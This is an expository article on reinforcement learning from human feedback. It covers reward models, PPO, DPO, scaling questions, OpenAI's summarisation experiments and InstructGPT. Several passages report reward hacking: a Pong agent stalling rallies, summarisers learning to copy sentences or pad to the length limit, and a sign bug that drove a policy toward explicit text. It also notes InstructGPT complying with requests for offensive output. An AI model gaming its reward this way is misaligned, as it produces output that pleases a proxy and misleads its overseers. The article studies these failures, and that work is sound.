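# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from summarisation research to production assistants, and whether it scales

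## How a model is trained on human preferences, and what it means for that to scale

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices of the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits qualities that are hard to put into a formula but fairly easy to recognise, such as whether a summary is faithful or a reply is useful. Researchers brought it to language models in 2019 and 2020, mainly for summarising text, and it became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

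RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers everything after the first long training run on web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into imitation of example answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on rewards that a program computes by testing the answer, for example by running code. RLHF belongs to the second category. Whether it scales depends on which of its parts developers enlarge, so this section describes those parts first.

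### From a text predictor to a policy

A pretrained language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with fragments about internet gambling law and plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

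Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the first correction. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 training prompts at this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The result is the starting policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

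Comparisons have advantages over writing more examples for the model to imitate. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to copy the poor examples in the data along with the good ones. A comparison shows the model an answer to avoid, which an example does not.

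### Comparisons and the reward model

A comparison is a record of a prompt, two answers and which of them a rater preferred. Stiennon and colleagues showed raters a Reddit post with two summaries and asked for the better one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having raters rank between four and nine answers at once; a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. The raters' judgements are noisy. InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other about as often, at 73%.

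The reward model turns these verdicts into a score. Developers usually take the SFT model, remove the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired choices, links the scores to the raters' behaviour:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

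If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over the comparisons. In the example, a rater who picks A produces a loss of 0.31 and one who picks B a loss of 1.31, so the surprising verdict pushes harder on the scores.

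The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own, and developers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to zero. The formula also assumes that a single hidden score for each answer underlies everyone's choices. When raters differ because they want different things, the fitted score is a compromise between them, and the formula treats their disagreement the same way as carelessness.

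### The reinforcement learning step

Now the policy trains on its own output. It receives a prompt, writes a complete answer, and gets the reward model's score for that answer as a whole. No rater takes part; InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this stage carried no human labels. An algorithm then shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that scored well. Maximising the score alone would be reckless, since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the rater, so the quantity to maximise has two terms:

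R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π_SFT a frozen copy of the model it started from. The first term rewards answers that the reward model rates highly. The second penalises the policy for making an answer more probable than it was after SFT, and β sets the size of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

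Suppose β is 0.2, and an odd answer scores 3.0 but has become ten million times more probable than it was under the SFT model. The natural logarithm of ten million is 16.1, so the penalty is 3.2 and the total is −0.2. A plainer answer that scores 1.0 and has only doubled in probability has a penalty of 0.14 and a total of 0.86, so training favours it. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 50-token answer becomes ten million times more probable if each token becomes only 38% more probable.

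Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text to limit the alignment tax, a loss of ability on other tasks.

For a given reward model and β, the best possible policy has an exact form:

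π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.2, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by 148; with β at 1, by 2.7. Nobody can write this policy down directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approach it by reinforcement learning instead.

Most early RLHF work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed on video games and simulated robots in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of the policy's output and making several passes of updates over that batch. For each token it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than another network, the value function, had predicted. Updates make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and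 those with a negative advantage less probable. PPO limits these updates by clipping the objective. Once a token's probability has moved 20% in the intended direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any restraint averaged −0.39. The clip does not make the KL penalty redundant, because it only limits each step from the previous policy, and many small steps can still carry a policy far from the SFT model.

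PPO is awkward to run because the policy, the frozen copy, the reward model and the value function are all in use at once, but it took far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the figures that Ouyang and colleagues reported for their largest models: 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, the underlying model. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second.) The reinforcement learning stage therefore used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, though this comparison leaves out the cost of the raters. There was plenty of room to use more computation, if that would help.

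### Two ways round the reinforcement learning

Best-of-n uses the reward model without training the policy at all. One samples n answers from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score. The literature commonly gives the KL divergence of this procedure from the original model as

log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0.64 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The figure grows slowly: sampling a thousand answers moves the distribution much less than the ten-million-fold shift above. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and not the exact value. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula rises without limit. For long answers the bound is close, because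 the same text hardly ever turns up twice among the n samples.

They also showed that, with the reward model as judge, best-of-n beats a single answer from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4. This is because the n answers and the single answer are n + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to score highest. Best-of-n is a good way to test a reward model because it involves no training run that could go wrong, but it requires generating n answers to every prompt.

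Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in terms of the policy:

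loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x)])

with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. This is the reward model's loss again, with the policy's own change in log-probability, times β, standing where the score used to be. Training raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

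DPO needs no sampling during training and no value function, but it learns from a fixed set of answers, usually written by an earlier model, so the policy gets no feedback on what it would write now. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still works better in practice, though he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify.

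### The standard that pretraining set

People who ask whether RLHF scales usually have pretraining in mind. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how prediction error on unseen text (the loss) falls as models, datasets and computation grow. In each case they found a power law, meaning that the loss is proportional to the quantity raised to a small negative power. For model size the exponent is about -0.076, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Ten times as much computation, used efficiently, cuts it by about 11%. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the results form a straight line over more than six orders of magnitude.

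These returns are modest, but the result is very useful because the line is straight. A developer can run small models, extend the line and know roughly what a large one will achieve before paying for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope differs between experimental settings, and that the law is a local empirical fit, not a universal theorem. Gains from pretraining shrink too, so shrinking gains from RLHF would not by themselves show that it scales worse. RLHF would scale worse if its curve flattened sooner than a power law, or if nobody could forecast the curve.

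RLHF fits the standard badly in two respects. First, pretraining reduces the same quantity that researchers measure, prediction error on text, whereas RLHF raises a proxy reward, the score from the reward model, in order to raise the gold reward, the better judgement that the score stands in for. Second, a win rate or a share of correct answers cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line cannot describe its growth for long.

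Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, addressed the second difficulty with an S-shaped curve defined by a starting score, a ceiling, a midpoint and a steepness. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Unlike a single score, the curve shows whether a change to the method raises the ceiling or only reaches the same ceiling sooner. However, their rewards were based on checkable mathematics answers, so the proxy problem hardly arose, and the result cannot be assumed to hold for human preferences without further evidence. Even with checkable rewards, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that extrapolation in mathematics was reliable only to about twice the computation, and that results in coding and planning were more erratic.

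### Five things that can grow

Scaling RLHF can mean collecting more comparisons, training a larger reward model, training a larger policy, optimising the policy further, or taking on tasks that are harder to judge. RLHF can work well when scaled in one of these ways and poorly when scaled in another.

If reward modelling scales with data, a reward model of fixed size should predict unseen human choices better each time the number of comparisons doubles. Prompts are a better measure of the amount of data than pairs, because the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine answers overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Accuracy near 100% is also unrealistic when raters agree only 73% of the time. If all comparisons were equally hard, that rate would mean an individual rater sides with the majority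 about 84% of the time, and even a perfect predictor of the majority would match individual choices no more often than that.

A larger reward model should likewise predict people's choices better from the same data, but accuracy is an intermediate result. The stronger evidence is that people prefer answers from a policy trained against the larger model, when the policy's size and training are held constant.

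Larger policies are better even before reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its performance after reinforcement learning, so a large model's high final score may owe little to the tuning. The relevant measure is each model's gain over its own SFT version, and whether that gain grows or shrinks with size. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) designed the experiments in *Does RLHF Scale?* to separate starting quality from the gain due to tuning. They first kept the SFT model fixed and varied the reward model and the number of sampled answers. Then they kept the reward model fixed and varied the policy, at roughly 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters.

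More optimisation can mean more training steps, more sampled answers per prompt, a larger n or a smaller β. The proxy reward will nearly always go up because the algorithm is designed to raise it, so the increase is not evidence that the answers have improved. Checking for improvement requires plotting the gold reward against computation or KL divergence, far enough to include the point where it may start to fall.

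When scaling means moving to tasks that are harder to judge, there is no obvious quantity to plot on the horizontal axis. The training setup stays the same size, but the rater's job grows from picking the better of two short summaries to checking a long proof or a large program. Testing this kind of scaling requires tasks where the experimenter has the right answer and the rater does not. The experimenter can then check whether the rater's choices still track correctness as difficulty increases, and whether training on those choices makes the policy right more often or only more convincing. A smooth curve for any of the other four kinds of scaling would not settle this, because they all treat the rater's verdict as the thing to be predicted. Türkoğlu notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely on checkable rewards, listed reinforcement learning on tasks without reliable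 evaluation as an open challenge.

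## The summarisation experiments of 2019 and 2020

Researchers combined comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning before they used the method on text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one in three to five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the robots and programs did, and the reward model scored the rest. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. The Atari programs needed 5,500 choices per game, and their results were less consistent. The method was most useful for behaviour that nobody knew how to score. For example, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips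 with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

One failure in these experiments influenced the later work on language. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on, and the model's scores there were unreliable. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

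### Sixty thousand labels and a model that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, cheerfully in one and with vivid physical description in the other. In the other two, it summarised either news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, named after the label ("too long; didn't read") that Reddit users put on summaries of their own posts.

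Raters supplied by the company Scale AI saw four samples at a time and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the source text over more samples. An earlier version had asked for marks from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently and their marks drifted as the policy changed. The reward model's formula extends the one for pairs:

P(rater picks b) = e^(r(b)) / [e^(r(1)) + e^(r(2)) + e^(r(3)) + e^(r(4))]

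With only two answers this reduces to the sigmoid of the difference in scores.

The style tasks needed little data. After training on 5,000 labels, raters preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels brought no clear improvement. The researchers also trained a policy on scores from a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Raters preferred the policy trained on a few thousand human judgements to this one 77% of the time.

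For summaries, the researchers collected up to 60,000 labels per dataset. They trained their main models with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without first training them to imitate human summaries. The table compares the 60,000-label model with the alternatives, giving the Reddit figure first and the news figure second. The researchers judged accuracy themselves on 30 texts from each dataset, and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it. The figures on copied sentences come from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

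| System | Sentences not found in the source | Accurate summaries out of 30 | How often raters preferred the feedback-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 96% / 92% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| SFT on human summaries | 97% / 84% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Feedback only | 29% / 3% | 26 / 29 | – |
| SFT, then feedback | 94% / 70% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Human reference summaries | 99% / 97% | – | 96% / 84% |
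| First three sentences of the source | – | – | 45% / 40% |

Raters preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model had learned to copy, and raters liked its summaries slightly less than those made by simply taking the first three sentences. It copied selectively, reusing a Reddit post's first three words in 28% of its summaries, but in only 0.2% when the post began with filler such as "hey" or "so". Ziegler and colleagues called these models "smart copiers", but noted that GPT-2 also skipped such openings before fine-tuning, so the reward model might have taught nothing beyond copying.

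The raters' instructions partly explain the copying. Raters were told to penalise information that did not appear in the text, but were told nothing about copying. GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, and copied sentences were usually true, whereas most of its summaries contained something the source did not support. Raters who cared only about accuracy would therefore have rewarded copying, and training would have made it more common.

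Raters also preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source to the human-written references. The researchers disagreed, because they found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI suspected that raters were taking a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is fair, so a rater in a hurry could choose whichever summary copied.

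The agreement rates fit the explanation that raters shared a shortcut that researchers did not. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best sample out of four 61% of the time, and two raters did so 46% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time. (Chance would give 25%.) On the cheerfulness task, raters agreed with researchers slightly more often than with one another, 44% against 38%. The margins of error are as large as five points, so chance could also explain this pattern.

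If raters consistently reward the wrong thing, a model trained on more of their labels will only learn it more exactly. The effect of using more labels was hard to make out. On Reddit, raters preferred the 60,000-label model to the 15,000-label one 79% of the time, but to the 30,000-label one only 40% of the time. On news, the 60,000-label model beat the 30,000-label one and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. Differences between training runs could account for much of this, but repeating each run with human raters to check was too expensive. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor.

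To avoid the Pong problem, the researchers gathered labels online. The system sent samples from the current policy to raters throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. The researchers thought that collecting data this way lowered its quality, but it did improve the summaries. On news, raters preferred the online model 65% of the time over one that had learned only from samples of the original GPT-2. On Reddit, the figure was 64% in the paper's results and 71% in its introduction.

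However, labels had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to check them. A careless rater's choices might already have shaped the reward model before anyone noticed. A fault in any component could also break the whole system. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy towards low-scoring text that was still fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

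Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting data in batches in future work. Researchers would train a reward model on a batch of labels, train the policy with that reward model frozen, and then ask raters to label samples from the new policy. Raters would still see the current policy's output, but they would not have to label it within half an hour.

### Better raters and slower collection

Many of the same researchers adopted this plan for the 2020 study, in which Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit posts. News articles were a poor test because their first three sentences already make a strong summary. The researchers filtered the TL;DR dataset to 123,169 posts, with reference summaries of at most 48 tokens. They then collected 64,832 comparisons in batches, now asking raters to choose between two summaries instead of four.

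The largest change was in how OpenAI treated the raters. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. This removed the incentive to rush, which OpenAI had blamed for the copying. The researchers trained each contractor, answered questions in a shared chat room and held individual video calls. They read many summaries themselves before explaining what they meant by quality, and kept checking whether the raters' choices matched their own.

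In 2020, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These percentages are not comparable with those from 2019, when raters chose among four summaries instead of two, because the rate of agreement expected by chance rose from 25% to 50%. Comparing the two rates within each study is more informative. Raters agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other in 2019, but at least as often in 2020.

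The comparisons also covered a wider range of summaries than one policy would produce. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, counted 47 different pairings of summary sources among the 92,858 training comparisons in OpenAI's released dataset, and 241 pairings in the validation portion. A reward model trained on both weak and strong summaries is more likely to give sensible scores as the policy changes.

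Besides having better raters, the 2020 study used larger policies than the 2019 one, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and started them from SFT on the Reddit references. This starting point seems to matter a great deal, since the 2019 model in the table above that had SFT before feedback wrote mostly new sentences. Managing raters carefully is a plausible cause of the better results, but the two studies do not isolate its effect.

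### How good the summaries were

Raters preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human references 61% of the time. For a supervised model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, it was about 70%.

The gap between 61% and 43% partly reflects the models' different training objectives. A model that imitated the reference summaries perfectly would win about half of its comparisons with them. The large supervised model, at 43%, was already close to that level, and there was little reason to expect a larger one to exceed it. Training on feedback instead rewarded summaries that raters preferred, which could be better than anything the Reddit user would have written.

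Beating the reference summaries also does not amount to human-level performance, because Reddit users had written them quickly for their own posts, and OpenAI acknowledges that people can write better ones. Raters gave the feedback-trained model's summaries the top overall score on a seven-point scale 45% of the time, and some of its summaries still contained inaccuracies. Because of the cost, the researchers did not test spending a similar sum on excellent human-written summaries and training a model on those. The experiment therefore shows that feedback worked better than imitating the existing summaries, but leaves open whether it would also work better than imitating very good ones.

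Length accounts for some of the advantage. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies came to write summaries as long as the rules allowed. Controlling for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate by about five points, to 65%, so length explains about a quarter of its original 20-point margin above 50%. The bias in the data looks slight. In the released comparisons, Huang and colleagues found a median length of 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones. The policy still reached the length limit because reinforcement learning strengthens any feature that reliably adds to the score.

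The models also worked on CNN/Daily Mail news articles, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts in their feedback data and written in a very different style. The models had read news during pretraining, but all the comparisons and reinforcement learning had used Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues describe the news summaries as nearly as good as the human-written references, and with length controlled, raters scored the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries higher than the references. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned something about summaries in general, not only those of Reddit posts. It is weaker evidence that the summaries were of high quality, because the news references are easy to beat. In the 2019 study, raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference 89% of the time.

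Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, during which the policy generated a million practice summaries, at roughly 28 GPU-seconds each. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had estimated about $25 of computation for an Atari run and $36 for five hours of rating at the US minimum wage. OpenAI argued that using feedback was still a cheaper way to improve quality than training a larger model, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback beat a supervised one ten times its size. That argument concerned one task at a time, and the savings would not carry over easily to a model meant to do everything if each task needed its own raters and training run.

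No open reproduction appeared until 2024, when Huang and colleagues repeated the pipeline with Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models again produced more accurate reward models and policies whose summaries beat the references more often. The two larger policies also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The reproduction confirms that the results hold for other models and another team, but it adds little about what people prefer because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged the summaries.

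The reproduction also suggests why the original was hard to copy. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, some of which look trivial. For example, many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill the unused space after it. SFT then ignores both, so the model never learns to stop writing. It would be easy to attribute the resulting long summaries to the raters' preference for length.

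### Why summaries suited the method

Summarisation had no good automatic score. The usual one, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human reference. It takes little computation, but it doesn't measure whether the summary is true. Swapping the names of two people in a story barely changes the score, and the supervised models of 2019 made just this kind of error. The supervised model also scored higher on ROUGE than the feedback-only model on both datasets, while raters preferred the feedback-only model by a wide margin. Since those raters were rewarding copying, neither ranking deserves much trust. The 2020 study ran a cleaner test. It optimised summaries for ROUGE and for the reward model separately, and people preferred the ones optimised for the reward model.

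People could judge summaries fairly quickly because they had the source to hand and only two short texts to check against it. Huang and colleagues point out that bad summaries usually go wrong in recognisable ways: they are inaccurate, leave out something important or invent facts. Short outputs also made training faster, so researchers could repeat experiments and find their mistakes. Reddit provided many human-written summaries for free, which researchers could use both to train the policy by imitation at first and as a fixed baseline for raters to compare it with.

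Even under these conditions, the judgements were difficult. One summary may be accurate but omit the main point, while another covers everything but gets a detail wrong, and careful people weigh these faults differently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe a summary's faults or correct them. This could help because people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real.

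A general assistant shares the first condition, since no formula measures the helpfulness of a reply, and this gives developers a strong reason to try the method. It lacks most of the others. Its answers can be long (Huang and colleagues give the example of a rater faced with 800 lines of generated code), and often there is no source text to check them against. OpenAI was already interested in questions whose answers take a lot of research to verify. It proposed giving raters tools, including trained models, to help them judge faster and more accurately, and later tried this kind of help on summaries of whole books. Users' requests also don't come with free reference answers, so developers have to pay people to write them.

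What counts as a good answer from an assistant is also less settled than what counts as a good summary. In 2020, OpenAI could explain to 80 contractors what it wanted from a summary and then measure how well their judgements agreed with its researchers'. People may disagree about what an assistant should do, and agreement with the researchers would then show only that raters had adopted the researchers' view. OpenAI wrote that year that researchers' labels would probably not be a suitable gold standard for such tasks, and that developers should hire raters from the groups the technology would affect and involve them in defining good behaviour.

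## From one task to a general assistant

In the summarisation experiments, the researchers chose the task and every rater knew it. A general assistant has to take its task from the prompt, which may ask for a short story, a translation or help with cancelling a subscription. Developers therefore need prompts that resemble real requests, and instructions that help raters compare answers to almost any of them. They also have to decide whether to prioritise helpfulness or avoiding harm when the two conflict, and check that training does not damage abilities that raters aren't assessing. OpenAI dealt with these problems in InstructGPT, its tuned version of GPT-3. Anthropic published a similar project a month later and made several of the decisions differently.

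### Finding the prompts

Customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. They typed the beginning of a text for it to continue, such as an unfinished list of baby names, so OpenAI had few instructions to train on. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to write the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks, some came with several worked examples, and some were based on uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained a model on these instructions by SFT alone and released a trial version in early 2021. Later versions trained on instructions that people typed when they tried this model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with models. OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts in this way.

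The researchers removed near-duplicate prompts, limited each user to about 200, and filtered personal details out of the training data. They also split the data by user, so that the test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to training. The prompts went into three datasets.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by raters | From customers | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
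| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT total overstates the variety of the data, because the researchers turned one instruction into several training prompts by attaching different worked examples. In the reward model's dataset, customers asked for a piece of writing in 46% of their prompts, asked open questions in 12%, and asked for ideas in 11% and a summary in only 4%. At least 96% of the data was in English.

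The choice of prompts seems to have mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than the one trained on fewer than 13,000 SFT examples. The researchers attribute this to public collections favouring tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

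### Instructing the raters

OpenAI chose its raters with a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers favoured candidates whose judgements matched their own at least 75% of the time, so some of the agreement among raters came from the selection. To check for this, the researchers hired a second group who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In a separate check, reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the raters predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters in the training set.

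So the preferences were not peculiar to a few individuals, but both groups of raters came from the same two suppliers. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. The raters had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. To save money, the researchers usually had only one rater judge each comparison.

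Raters were instructed to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested asking which answer the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. Raters put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because these were what the researchers really cared about. Training the model to refuse requests would have required decisions that the researchers wanted to postpone, since the right level of caution depends on the application and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests.

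As a result, InstructGPT mostly did what it was told, even when it should not have. On an automatic measure of toxic language, the 175-billion-parameter version scored 0.196 when the prompt asked for respectful text, less toxic than GPT-3's 0.233. When the prompt asked for text that was as biased and offensive as possible, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. Without either request, the two models scored about the same. Training brought no improvement on two tests of social bias.

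The researchers suspect that the instructions also taught the model to hedge, because they told raters to reward humility. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. It also accepted false premises, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of questions with false premises in the training data.

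### Paying the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could fit the comparisons better, but its training was sometimes unstable. This was a particular problem because the value function in PPO starts as a copy of the reward model. The larger model would also have required much more compute during PPO, and in early trials the smaller one produced equally good policies. Using one reward model also made the three policies easier to compare.

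During PPO, each policy wrote 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt. This lowered its scores on several standard language tests, so the researchers added a term to the quantity that training maximises:

average of R(x,y) + γ · average of log π(z)

R(x,y) is the usual reward with its KL penalty, averaged over the policy's answers to customers' prompts. The second average is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data and rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The researchers set β, the size of the KL penalty, to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote. The models trained with this mixture are called InstructGPT.

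The next table gives scores on four tests whose prompts included worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model has to pick which of four continuations of a passage makes sense.

| Test | GPT-3 175B | SFT 175B | PPO without pretraining text, 175B | InstructGPT 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
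| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |

Without pretraining text in the training mix, PPO lowered the largest model's scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Adding the text recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on translation, and raters liked the answers just as much. It helped less when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning does not seem to be the main cause of that loss.

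A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. When the researchers raised β on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to as much as 2, a hundred times its usual value, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, whereas the extra term covers a much wider range of text. The extra term did not remove the alignment tax permanently, however. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on the two reading tests drifted from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

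### What it means to beat a model 100 times larger

In the project's best-known result, raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, an introduction with worked examples that steers it towards following instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 85% corresponds to a lead of 1.73 and 71% to a lead of 0.90, so a well-chosen prompt closed roughly half the gap without any training. Raters also preferred the large InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time, which is the best measure here of what the comparisons and reinforcement learning added.

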